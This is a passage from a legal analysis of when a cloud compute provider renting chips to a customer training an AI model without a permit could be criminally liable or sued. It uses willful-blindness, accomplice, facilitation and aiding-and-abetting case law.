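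It is less clear whether failing to ask is enough. The Supreme Court criticised the lower court's test for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowledge. But it also cited, as agreeing with its own test, a ruling that accepted an intentional failure to investigate. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a man whom strangers had offered $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness said that people in the van had talked audibly about unloading marijuana. The judges held, in a ruling that does not bind other courts, that a jury could reasonably treat his failure to ask questions as deliberate ignorance. Harbor's silence about the permit would be safer than his, but only because the signs are less obvious.

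### Whether avoided knowledge is knowledge

Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*. He wrote, "Willful blindness is not knowledge", and argued that judges should not extend a statute to a different state of mind because they consider it equally bad. He pointed out that someone can see a high probability that a fact is true and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that courts needed the doctrine, since jurors may infer actual knowledge from a person's behavior, including any efforts to avoid confirmation.

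The majority in *Jewell* thought many drug couriers could truthfully testify that they did not know what they were carrying. If the law required actual knowledge, the majority reasoned, jurors could convict those couriers only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law.

That leaves the moral question of whether contrived ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Kennedy compared a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court with one who avoids learning that the client is lying. He did not find it obvious that they were equally culpable, and suggested that the answer might depend on why the second lawyer stayed ignorant.

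The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch takes a position between Kennedy's and the majority's. He argues that some deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge because people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something risky. Ginther, Shen and colleagues note in *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) that Sarch would even extend the doctrine to reckless ignorance. They also cite Ira Robbins, who thinks deliberate avoidance cannot justify punishment under a statute that requires knowledge, but recommends that legislatures sometimes require only recklessness.

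Sarch's approach fits a compute provider fairly well because checking is so easy. Jewell might have had to take a car apart in front of the people who gave it to him, whereas Harbor has to write to a government office. But two managers who avoid writing may still deserve different treatment. One would have signed the contract even after reading a letter confirming that Aster had no permit, and it is hard to see why never receiving the letter should reduce the blame. The other would have cancelled on reading it, and seems less culpable than someone who reads it and signs. The *Global-Tech* conditions do not distinguish between them. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defence, although a judge may tell jurors to consider an innocent motive, such as fear for one's safety.

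### What a company knows

A prosecutor also has to show that an individual's beliefs count as Harbor's. American federal courts generally count employees' knowledge as the company's, so what Aster's founder told the account manager over lunch is Harbor's knowledge, even if no director ever hears of it. English law has traditionally counted only the knowledge of the directors and senior officers who act as the company's "directing mind", though a 2023 statute extended this to senior managers for economic crimes. An English court would therefore probably not treat what the account manager heard as Harbor's knowledge.

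Attributing one employee's knowledge to the company does not help a prosecutor if no single employee knows enough. Suppose Harbor's security team can tell from chip readings that Aster is training a model. The billing team can see that the run has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A salesperson has heard that Aster never applied for a permit, but doesn't know how large the run is. None of these facts is suspicious on its own, since only large runs need a permit, but together they make up the whole offence.

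*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) allows a court to combine what different employees know. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. One customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for a smaller sum, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a colleague knew another part and someone else knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The federal appeals court in Boston approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees and that the company knows the sum of the parts. On this theory of collective knowledge, Harbor knew that Aster was carrying out a prohibited run.

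Other courts have refused to combine what different employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), a fraud case brought by investors, the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the particular officials responsible for the company's statements. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit overturned a verdict because the jury might have combined innocent pieces of knowledge from employees who did not know what the others were doing. If courts allowed that, a company could be found to "know" something that had never occurred to anyone in it. Its actual fault would be poor internal communication, which is closer to negligence.

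The collective theory is easiest to defend where the company itself has a duty to put the facts together. The bank had to file its own reports, and a compute provider with a know-your-customer duty would be in a similar position. The theory is much harder to justify as a basis for finding Harbor guilty of Aster's offence, because helping someone commit a crime normally involves at least one person who understands what is going on.

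Prosecutors may not need the theory if Harbor's managers separated the teams on purpose. If the managers did so once they were nearly sure what Aster was doing, they deliberately avoided confirming it, and their state of mind counts as Harbor's. If they did so years earlier for all customers, they had no belief about Aster when they did it, and a court applying *Global-Tech* would probably not find willful blindness. A provider could therefore separate its teams before it suspects any customer, so that its staff rarely come to suspect one.

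### Four decisions at Harbor

**Harbor sells encrypted clusters to every customer.** This limits what staff can see, but it isn't willful blindness towards Aster, because nobody at Harbor believes that Aster in particular lacks a permit, though managers may be sure that some customer will eventually break the law. Treating all customers alike also helps a supplier when its intentions are in dispute. Just Security contrasts FedEx, which shipped for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for anyone else, with the advertising site Backpage, whose staff rewrote prostitution adverts to help customers evade detection. Prosecutors dropped their case against FedEx and won convictions at Backpage.

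**Harbor offers encryption to Aster after a red flag.** This offer goes to one customer and follows a warning, so a jury could easily see it as deliberate. Harbor's lawyers could reply that one unanswered question about a permit may show only a risk, not a high probability. They could also reply that encryption does not hide whether Aster has a permit, so the prosecution would have to show that Harbor was avoiding some other fact, such as whether Aster was training one large model or several small ones.

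If Harbor deletes every customer's usage records after 30 days to save storage, the deletion is little evidence that it was avoiding the truth about Aster. If a manager who is nearly certain of what Aster is doing has the records wiped before anyone can analyse them, that is a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth. If staff have already read the records, Harbor has actual knowledge and the deletion is evidence of it. Kennedy wrote in dissent that attempts to eliminate evidence may justify an inference of knowledge. Deleting records to frustrate an investigation may itself be a crime.

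**Harbor tells staff not to ask.** An order not to ask is an action, so the prosecution does not have to argue about whether silence alone counts. It still has to prove what the person giving the order believed. A general rule against prying into customers' projects, adopted for privacy, is a weak basis for a case. An email saying "no more permit questions to Aster" would be a strong one if it was sent after Aster had ignored two such questions and the analyst had put the odds at nine in ten. Asking its lawyers whether the contract was legal would not help Harbor if it hid the size of the run from them, which is close to what Pentalpha did.

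### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

Most of these cases depend on jurors separating a high probability from a merely substantial risk. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can do that, in a series of experiments with 1,326 American adults recruited online. The experiments used 30 short stories about a man called John who causes some harm, for instance by leaving planks on a bike trail. Each story had five versions, in which John acted purposefully, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. Participants read only one version of each story.

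In one experiment, 201 people read stories about a character named John and, with the legal definitions in front of them, chose the one that matched his state of mind. They were right 78 per cent of the time when he acted purposefully and 88 per cent when he was blameless, but only 50 per cent when he acted knowingly, 40 per cent when he was reckless and 48 per cent when he was negligent. Guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Nine criminal law professors sorted the same stories and got 84 per cent right, so the stories were not too unclear to sort.

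Other participants rated how much punishment John deserved, from 0 to 9. They punished knowing and reckless conduct about equally, and reading the definitions first made no real difference. Even people who were good at sorting the mental states did not clearly punish knowing conduct more than reckless conduct.

Poor wording is part of why people struggle to tell culpable mental states apart. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) reports new experiments with 1,613 people, in which rewritten definitions raised correct answers from 40 to 47 per cent for recklessness and from 48 to 63 per cent for negligence. Participants still punished knowing and reckless conduct almost equally, at an average of 4.9 and 4.8. The boundaries between the categories are also vague. The article quotes a Colorado ruling that pointing a revolver with a single bullet at someone and pulling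 the trigger creates a substantial risk, even though the chance of death is at most one in six. Nobody has fixed the percentage at which a risk becomes a high probability.

In the early 1990s, Paul Robinson and John Darley did find that people assigned more blame for knowing than for reckless conduct. But their participants saw all the versions of each story together, which made the differences hard to miss.

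In both of these later studies, people judged whether John knew that harm would follow. A missing permit is an existing fact, like drugs in a car. Ginther and colleagues tested facts of that kind in 2018, in six experiments with 628 people and nine offences, such as selling alcohol to a minor and buying stolen goods. People distinguished the mental states better for facts than for harm. When John thought there was "a good chance" that the fact was true, 58 per cent correctly called him reckless and 18 per cent said he knew.

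Under a statute that mentioned no mental state, fewer than half of participants convicted a negligent John, 82 per cent convicted a reckless one and 88 per cent convicted one who knew. The researchers then added the word "knowingly" to the statute in bold, defined it and explained that a crime requires a guilty mind. About four in five people still convicted the reckless John. When the researchers also asked those participants to name his mental state, 33 per cent said that he knew, up from 18 per cent. The researchers suspect that people first decide that he deserves punishment and then, perhaps without noticing, conclude that he had the knowledge the statute requires.

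Real trials might turn out differently. The participants did not deliberate, hear a defence lawyer or receive instructions about reasonable doubt, and the researchers expect that these would have changed the results. The stories also always revealed that the incriminating fact was true, but the same is true of most real trials. A jury judging Harbor would know from the start that Aster had no permit.

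If jurors behave roughly like these participants, a law that requires knowledge protects providers less than its wording suggests. The manager who signed when the chance was one in three should be acquitted under such a law, but might well be convicted. Much of the protection would then come from prosecutors who decline weak cases and judges who stop them before they reach a jury. A judge also decides whether to instruct jurors on deliberate ignorance. Under the Ninth Circuit guidance, the judge should do so only if jurors could rationally find willful blindness after rejecting the evidence of actual knowledge.

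This doesn't prove that legislatures should abandon the distinction. Shen and colleagues warn that how people punish does not settle how the law should, and Ginther and colleagues suggest that requiring knowledge may be useful as a margin of safety against jurors who wrongly conclude that a defendant had suspicions. But the word "knowingly" alone seems unlikely to hold jurors to a knowledge standard. Drafters who want such a standard could tie it to an event that jurors can check, such as a written notice from the permit office, and make the provider liable if it keeps the chips running after receiving the notice.

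## When does criminal law treat a supplier as an accomplice?

Suppose a jury decides that Harbor knew Aster had no permit, either because the account manager heard it over lunch or because someone deliberately avoided confirming it. To convict Harbor, a prosecutor would still have to show that renting out the chips made it an accomplice to Aster's offence. American judges have disagreed for about a century over whether a supplier becomes an accomplice by knowing what a customer is doing and not caring. Under federal law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime faces the same maximum sentence as the person who commits it.

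### Counterfeit bills and stolen silver

Judge Learned Hand made the classic argument for requiring purpose in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit bills to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, who was arrested after trying to spend them. All three knew the bills were fake. Prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession, arguing that he knew Regno would probably resell the bills.

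In United States v. Peoni (2d Cir. 1938), Peoni sold counterfeit bills to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey, and Peoni was convicted as an accessory to Dorsey's possession of them. Judge Learned Hand reviewed definitions of an accessory dating back to medieval England. None depended on how likely the crime was to follow from the help, and all required the accessory to take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". The court reversed the conviction because Peoni's interest ended when Regno paid him, and he did not care what Regno did next. Hand added that an innocent person who took the bills from Dorsey could have sued Peoni and won, because civil law uses a different test.

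Hand also worried that if a seller were an accessory to every later crime he could foresee, prosecutors could try him wherever the goods turned up, perhaps thousands of miles away. Similarly, if Harbor rented chips to a broker, knowing that some of the broker's tenants would probably ignore the permit law, *Peoni* would protect Harbor from liability for those tenants' offences.

Eighteen months later, Judge Parker took the opposite view in the Fourth Circuit's *Backun v. United States* (1940). Backun kept stolen silverware hidden in his home in New York. There was no market for second-hand silver there, but Zucker travelled through the South and could sell it to pawnbrokers. Backun sold him the silverware cheaply and partly on credit. Backun was charged with transporting stolen goods worth at least $5,000 across state lines, and his defence was that Zucker had done all the carrying.

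Parker reasoned that someone who gives a criminal the means to commit a felony, knowing how the criminal will use them, is plainly guilty even if he charges for them. Someone who sells a gun to a buyer he knows is planning a murder would not escape conviction by proving that he got full price. Because the seller could refuse, he assents to the crime by selling. Parker limited the argument to felonies, which he thought every citizen had a moral duty to prevent.

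*Backun* is a weaker precedent than its gun-seller example suggests. The court did not have to decide whether an indifferent seller is an accomplice, because there was evidence that Backun wanted Zucker to take the silver south. It still reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000, and one of the three judges agreed only with the result.

In Hand's view, a seller who makes an ordinary sale has not joined the buyer's crime if he would be just as happy for the buyer to give it up. In Parker's view, the seller joins the crime when he chooses to go ahead with the sale although he could refuse. Harbor's account manager, who knows about the missing permit and does not care, is an accomplice under Parker's rule if the permit offence is a felony, but not under Hand's. Some legal scholars would go further than Parker and also punish reckless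 help.

### The Model Penal Code chooses purpose

The American Law Institute agreed with Hand that an accomplice must act with purpose. Section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code* makes someone an accomplice if they solicit an offence, or help to plan or commit it, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. An early draft would also have covered people who knowingly gave substantial help, but the Institute rejected that part.

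The *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023) follow this wording and include people who have a legal duty to prevent the offence and fail to make a proper effort to do so. They too must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. If a future law required providers to shut down training runs that lack a permit, a provider that left the chips on because it wanted such a run to finish could become an accomplice.

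The Code requires an accomplice to have purpose towards the customer's conduct. If a crime consists of causing a result, the accomplice needs only the mental state towards that result that the crime itself requires. The New Hampshire General Court's *Title LXII* contains the same exception. If a customer recklessly causes deaths by training and releasing a model, a provider that wanted the training and release to go ahead, and recklessly ignored the risk of deaths, could be an accomplice to reckless homicide without wanting anyone to die. A provider that was indifferent to the training would not be an accomplice, even if it was reckless about the deaths.

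The Code's drafters deliberately left open whether purpose must extend to surrounding circumstances, such as a missing permit. The Code therefore does not settle whether a Harbor executive who wants Aster's model finished, and suspects but does not know that the permit is missing, is an accomplice. A legislature writing a compute law could settle the question by stating what the provider must know about the permit.

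Federal courts use a similar test for complicity. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2475 Intent* reports that all courts seem to agree on requiring specific intent, also called a "purposive attitude". The manual adds that prosecutors must produce evidence that the accomplice knew he was furthering the crime, so they have to prove both knowledge and specific intent.

### Sugar and morphine

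Suppliers rarely say they want their customers' crimes to succeed, so prosecutors usually ask jurors to infer that intent from how the supplier did business. The leading cases on that inference concern conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, rather than complicity, but the courts faced the same question of whether a seller who knows about a crime has joined it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) arose from twenty-two illegal stills near Utica, New York. Prosecutors charged wholesalers who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with the distillers. One wholesaler had refused a distiller credit, saying, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." The Second Circuit had reversed the sellers' convictions, holding that a seller of innocent goods does not join a crime merely by knowing what the buyer will do.

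The Supreme Court agreed with the outcome for the narrower reason that nothing showed the sellers knew the distillers had conspired with one another. Prosecutors did not argue that selling to a distiller while knowing his plans was itself a conspiracy with him, so the Court did not rule on that question.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. Its customer, Dr. Tate, practised in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but Tate ordered 79,000 half-grain tablets between November 1937 and January 1940. The company sent him a sticker urging him to stock up at a discount. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that doctors with drug convictions were using it as a source. About 27 per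 cent of the 204 doctors convicted of narcotics offences were its customers, although the country had more than 1,350 wholesalers.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. It contrasted morphine with sugar, which anyone may buy and sell. Because the law restricts morphine, a huge order gives the seller much stronger evidence of the buyer's plans, and promoting the drug with discounts mostly creates illegal demand. But the Court said in a footnote that a seller who knew of the buyer's illegal use might escape a conspiracy charge, even after a continuous course of sales, if the seller did nothing to stimulate the purchases.

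AI chips are somewhere between sugar and morphine. Anyone in the United States can rent them for ordinary purposes, although export rules restrict where advanced chips can be sent. A permit law would move very large orders closer to morphine, because a provider would know that some customers could not lawfully use that much compute. The analogy is imperfect because the permit law in the Harbor case restricts the customer's training run, not the sale of chips.

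Direct Sales also argued that it had done its legal duty by collecting the order form the law required for every purchase. The Court rejected this argument because it would have protected even a written agreement to supply illegal sales, as long as the forms were in order. Likewise, a compute provider could not expect a copy of a permit to protect it if other evidence showed that it was helping the customer break the law.

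### Lauria's answering service

The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria* (1967) brought these rulings together in a case about a telephone answering service. Police were investigating three prostitutes who used Lauria's service to take calls from clients. An undercover policewoman signed up and hinted strongly that she was a prostitute, and the office manager assured her that the service was discreet. After his arrest, Lauria said that nine or ten of his customers were prostitutes and that "as long as they pay their bills we tolerate them." He admitted that he had been a client of one of them and so knew she was a prostitute.

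In *People v. Lauria*, prosecutors charged the owner of a telephone answering service with conspiracy to commit prostitution. The court found that he knew some customers were using the service for prostitution, but that there was insufficient evidence he intended to further their crimes. It held that a jury may infer intent from knowledge if the supplier has a special interest in the crime, and described ways to prove such an interest. A compute provider's position differs under each.

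A supplier may have *a stake in the crime*. The court's example was an English landlord who knowingly rented a room to a prostitute at a grossly inflated price. If Aster pays the same $2 per chip per hour as other customers, Harbor has no special stake. If Harbor charged Aster $4 because it knew no other provider would accept a customer without a permit, the extra $216 million would look like a share of the proceeds. A Harbor chief executive with a private investment in Aster would have an even clearer stake.

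The service may have *no legitimate use*. The court mentioned marked cards sold to casinos, and tip-offs to criminals about police movements. Rented chips do have legitimate uses, such as weather forecasting and film production. But Harbor could add a service with no apparent legitimate use, such as spreading one training run across several invented accounts so that no account passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

The third route is *disproportionate volume*, meaning that the customer buys far more than any legitimate purpose requires, or that illegal sales make up much of the supplier's business. The size of Aster's order is weak evidence on its own, because a company with a permit would need just as many chips. It would be stronger evidence if Aster had told Harbor that it was training a small translation model. Counting illegal sales as a share of business puts small firms at greater risk, because a contract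 the size of Aster's could bring in half of a specialised provider's revenue but a tiny share of Amazon's. The same rental could therefore support an inference of intent against the specialised provider but not against Amazon.

The court then suggested that knowledge alone might be enough when the crime is very serious. Its examples were an answering service that knowingly helped customers collect ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money, and a petrol seller who knew the buyer was making firebombs for terrorists. It refused to extend this to misdemeanours such as prostitution, because the duty to avoid helping a crime grows with the crime's seriousness. It left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony, and was especially unsure about felonies that are "merely prohibited wrongs", acts that are criminal only because a statute forbids them.

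Training without a permit is a crime of that kind. If a legislature made it a felony, *Lauria* would not settle whether the account manager's knowledge was enough to convict Harbor. If the manager knew that Aster was training a model to help it release a pathogen, the manager would resemble the petrol seller. But a provider is far less likely to know about such a plan than about a missing permit.

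The *Lauria* court noted that the state had other ways to act against indifferent suppliers. It could license answering services and revoke the licences of those that tolerated prostitution, or make it a separate crime to provide the service to prostitutes.

### Finding out after the run has started

Criminal intent also depends on when the supplier learns the facts. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Rosemond and two others drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers fired a gun. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug crime even if someone else had fired it.

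In Rosemond v. United States (2014), the Supreme Court held that someone who actively participates in a crime, knowing its full scope, intends that crime, even if they join reluctantly. But to be guilty of aiding an armed drug deal, Rosemond had to know about the gun in advance, meaning early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. The trial judge had not explained this to the jury, so the Court sent the case back.

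Harbor can withdraw more easily than a drug dealer in the middle of a sale. If the manager learns on day 40 that Aster has no permit, the run is still weeks short of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Harbor can shut off the chips without endangering anyone. If Harbor continues, it knew early enough to satisfy *Rosemond*. If the manager learns on the last day, when nearly all the computation is done, a jury would have much less reason to find that Harbor chose to help an offence.

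The ruling does not settle whether an ordinary rental counts as active participation. In a footnote, the Court expressed no view on whether people who "incidentally facilitate" a crime have the necessary intent. Its example was a gun-store owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how he will use the gun. Prosecutors would emphasise that Harbor, unlike a gun seller, serves its customer every day for three months and repairs the machines when they fail. Harbor's lawyers would reply that it does this for every customer. The prosecutors' argument would be much stronger if Harbor lent engineers to Aster.

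Justice Alito, who dissented in part, thought that the Court's earlier cases conflicted on whether knowledge was enough. He also accused the majority of confusing intent with motive. He wrote that someone who goes to work only to keep their family from poverty still intends to do a full day's work. That distinction could hurt a provider that says it cared only about the rent. If Aster pays in full whether or not the run works, Harbor has no reason to want it to succeed. But if the last $100 million is due only when the model is finished, Harbor intends the run to succeed, even though its motive is still money.

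### Separate crimes for knowing helpers

Because accomplice liability carries the full penalty for the customer's crime, some legislatures have created separate offences for people who help without wanting the crime to happen. New York calls this criminal facilitation. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the fourth degree*, people are guilty if they provide the means or opportunity for a crime, believe they are probably aiding someone who intends to commit it, and in fact aid a felony. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of 364 days in jail, far less than the maximum for most felonies.

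The penalty rises with the seriousness of the customer's crime. The New York State Senate's *Criminal facilitation in the second degree* covers people who believe they are probably helping someone commit a class A felony, the state's most serious category, which includes murder. Under *Article 115* of the state's Penal Law, this is a class C felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Both offences require the same mental state.

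"Believing it probable" is a lower standard than knowledge but a higher one than recklessness. "Probable" ordinarily means more likely than not. Harbor's manager accepted an estimate that there was a one in three chance Aster had no permit, so the manager did not believe an offence probable. If the analyst had said six in ten, the manager could be guilty of facilitation, although that would probably fall short of the high probability that willful blindness requires. New York prosecutors must also show that the manager thought Aster intended to commit a crime, which would be difficult if Aster seemed merely to have forgotten the paperwork.

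Congress has used a knowledge standard in the statutes against material support for terrorism. Section 2339A of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who provides support or resources "knowing or intending" that people will use them to prepare or carry out certain crimes, including offences involving biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Support covers almost any property or service, so it would include rented computers. A supplier can be guilty even if no attack takes place. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or life if someone dies.

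A provider that knew a customer was training a model to prepare for a biological attack could therefore already be guilty under section 2339A, even if it did not care whether the attack happened. The statute does not cover the Aster case, because training without a permit is not one of the offences it lists, but a legislature could borrow its wording for a permit offence.

Section 2339B covers support for organisations that the government has designated as terrorist. The provider must know that the organisation is designated, or that it engages in terrorism, but does not have to know how the support will be used. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors need not prove that the provider intended to further terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. A compute law built on the same pattern would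 have the government publish a list of banned customers and punish any provider that knowingly served one, even if the provider knew nothing about the model being trained or the model was harmless.

### English law after *Jogee*

English courts have been more willing than Hand was to treat an indifferent supplier as an accomplice. In *National Coal Board v. Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator saw that a coal lorry was nearly four tons overweight. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court convicted the board of aiding the driver's offence even though the operator had nothing to gain. Mr Justice Devlin said that someone who sells a gun for use in a murder can be guilty even if he is interested only in the profit.

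The United Kingdom's Supreme Court also narrowed accomplice liability in *R v Jogee* (2016), but in a different respect. Jogee had encouraged a friend during a confrontation at a house, and the friend stabbed a man to death. For about thirty years, courts had allowed murder convictions in such cases if the defendant and the killer had set out to commit one crime together and the defendant foresaw that the other might kill. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because foresight may be evidence of an intention to assist but is not the same as that intention. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder.

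Under *Jogee*, an accomplice must intend to assist the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. The Court accepted that a supplier can intend to assist without caring whether the buyer commits the crime. Harbor could therefore be an accomplice in the knowledge version of the case, but not in the recklessness version, where the manager only suspected that the permit was missing.

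Parliament had already gone further in the Serious Crime Act 2007. Sections 44 to 46, which apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, make it an offence to encourage or assist crime, even if the expected crime never happens. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist. Section 45 requires only a belief that the offence will be committed and that the act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a supplier who believes that a customer will commit one of several offences but is not sure which. The maximum penalty is generally the same as for the expected offence.

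Section 47 makes the belief requirement less protective than it sounds. The helper must believe that the other person will carry out the act, but need only be reckless about the circumstances that make it a crime. Harbor's manager believes that Aster will train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and is aware of a real chance that Aster has no permit. On the wording of the Act, that could be enough. The manager would have a defence if renting out the chips was reasonable in the circumstances, which a court would judge partly by the seriousness of the expected offence.

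### The man who sold Iraq its mustard gas ingredient

The case of Frans van Anraat is probably the closest precedent for a trader whose lawful-looking product was used to cause mass harm. In the 1980s, van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought large quantities of thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it through a chain of companies to Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq. Textile makers use thiodiglycol in dyeing, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one chemical step. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, including in the 1988 attack on Halabja.

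Van Anraat said he had thought the chemical was for the textile industry. A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court took off six months in 2009 because the case had gone on too long. Dutch law treats consciously accepting a considerable chance of a result as a form of intent, so prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted anyone gassed. The appeal court went further and found that he was aware that Iraq would make mustard gas from his chemical and use it in the war.

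The courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide. Killing is genocide only if the killers intend to destroy a group, here the Kurds, and the evidence did not show that he knew of such an intention. Knowing that a customer would commit terrible crimes was therefore not enough for the most serious charge, which also required knowing of the intention that defines genocide.

A compute provider is less likely than van Anraat to have this kind of knowledge. While he was trading, newspapers and United Nations investigators were reporting on gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, and anyone who knew the chemical could work out what it was for. Harbor has no comparable evidence of what Aster's model will do. But if Aster had already used one model in an attack and came back for more chips, Harbor's position would be much closer to his. The legitimate uses of chips would then be no better a defence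 than the use of thiodiglycol in dyeing cloth.

### The four versions of Harbor under each rule

The following table rests on three assumptions: Aster trained its model without a permit, doing so is a felony that each rule covers, and what Harbor's manager knew counts as the company's knowledge. The last assumption is the least secure in England. Harbor rents to Aster on ordinary terms, except in the purpose version.

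| Rule | Mental state | Penalty | Purpose | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Peoni* and Model Penal Code 2.06 | Purpose | Same as for the customer's crime | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| *Backun* | Knowledge, for felonies | Same as for the customer's crime | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| *Direct Sales* | Knowledge plus intent, shown by active promotion or a stake | Federal conspiracy penalty | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
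| *Lauria* | Knowledge plus special interest; perhaps knowledge alone for very serious crimes | California conspiracy penalty | Liable | Uncertain, because lack of a permit is a "merely prohibited" wrong | Not liable | Not liable |
| *Rosemond* | Active participation with advance knowledge | Same as for the customer's crime | Liable | Open question | Not liable | Not liable |
| New York facilitation, fourth degree | Belief that a crime is probable | Up to 364 days | Liable | Liable | Not liable at one chance in three | Not liable |
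| Material-support wording (section 2339A) | Knowledge or intent | Up to 15 years; life if someone dies | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| *Jogee* | Intention to assist, with knowledge of the facts | Same as for the customer's crime | Liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Serious Crime Act 2007, sections 44 and 45 | Intention or belief; recklessness about circumstances | Generally up to the customer's maximum | Liable | Liable, unless renting was reasonable | Possibly liable, unless renting was reasonable | Not liable |
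| Dutch complicity (van Anraat) | Intent, including conscious acceptance of a considerable chance | Maximum one-third lower than for the main crime | Liable | Liable | Possibly liable | Not liable |

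## When can people harmed by a customer sue the supplier?

Suppose Aster releases its finished model, and a criminal gang uses it to shut down a regional power grid in January. People die in unheated homes, and burst pipes flood thousands of buildings. The police never find the gang, and Aster has spent all its money on chips, so the victims' lawyers consider suing Harbor.

People harmed by the blackout cannot win just by pointing to the missing permit, because training without one is illegal but does not by itself injure anyone. They have to identify a wrong that caused the blackout and connect Harbor to it. They could argue that Harbor knowingly helped someone else commit the wrong, which is called civil aiding and abetting. Or they could argue that Harbor was itself careless in renting out the chips, which they can do even if nobody there suspected anything.

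### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading American case on civil aiding and abetting is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Bernard Welch shot and killed Michael Halberstam, a doctor, while burgling his home. Welch lived with Linda Hamilton, who typed letters to the buyers of his stolen goods and kept records of what they paid. The court held her liable for Halberstam's death, although she had not gone on any of the burglaries and did not know of any plan to kill.

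The judges drew three elements from older cases, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) later took them as its starting point:

1. The person whom the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
2. When helping, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a role in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the main wrong.

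The judges decided whether help was substantial by looking at the nature of the act, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship to the wrongdoer, and the defendant's state of mind. Typing one letter is trivial, but Hamilton had knowingly done the paperwork of a criminal business for years. She was liable for the killing as well as the thefts because a helper is also liable for other foreseeable wrongs committed as part of the venture, and violence is a foreseeable result of breaking into homes at night.

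Harbor gave Aster far more help than Hamilton gave Welch, since no one can train a large model without chips. But the victims would have trouble identifying a wrong that Harbor knowingly helped. They could do so easily if Aster's founder had planned the blackout and told Harbor's manager. However, Harbor had no dealings with the gang, and Aster's only wrong may have been releasing a dangerous model carelessly. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American common law from the institute that wrote the Model Penal Code, a helper must know that the other person's conduct breaches a duty. Harbor's manager could know that Aster lacked a permit without knowing that it was endangering the public.

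### Serving ISIS like any other user

In 2016 Congress gave American victims of international terrorism the right to sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", and named *Halberstam* as the framework for courts to follow. The Supreme Court first interpreted that law in *Taamneh*. A gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise money on their platforms for years, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS content to likely viewers.

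The justices unanimously ended the suit before trial. They accepted that the family had alleged the first two *Halberstam* elements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they were playing some sort of role in its activities. But the family had not adequately alleged the third element, that the companies knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like their other users, and the family did not allege that the attackers had planned the shooting on the platforms.

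The Court explained that a plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other. The family had little evidence that the companies helped with this particular attack, so they would have needed strong evidence that the companies intended to help with it. The Court was ultimately asking whether a defendant had consciously and culpably taken part in a wrong so as to help "make it succeed". That phrase goes back to Learned Hand's opinion in *Peoni*, the counterfeit-money case. Hand thought civil law used a different test, but victims suing under the 2016 law must now meet one close to the test he applied to criminals.

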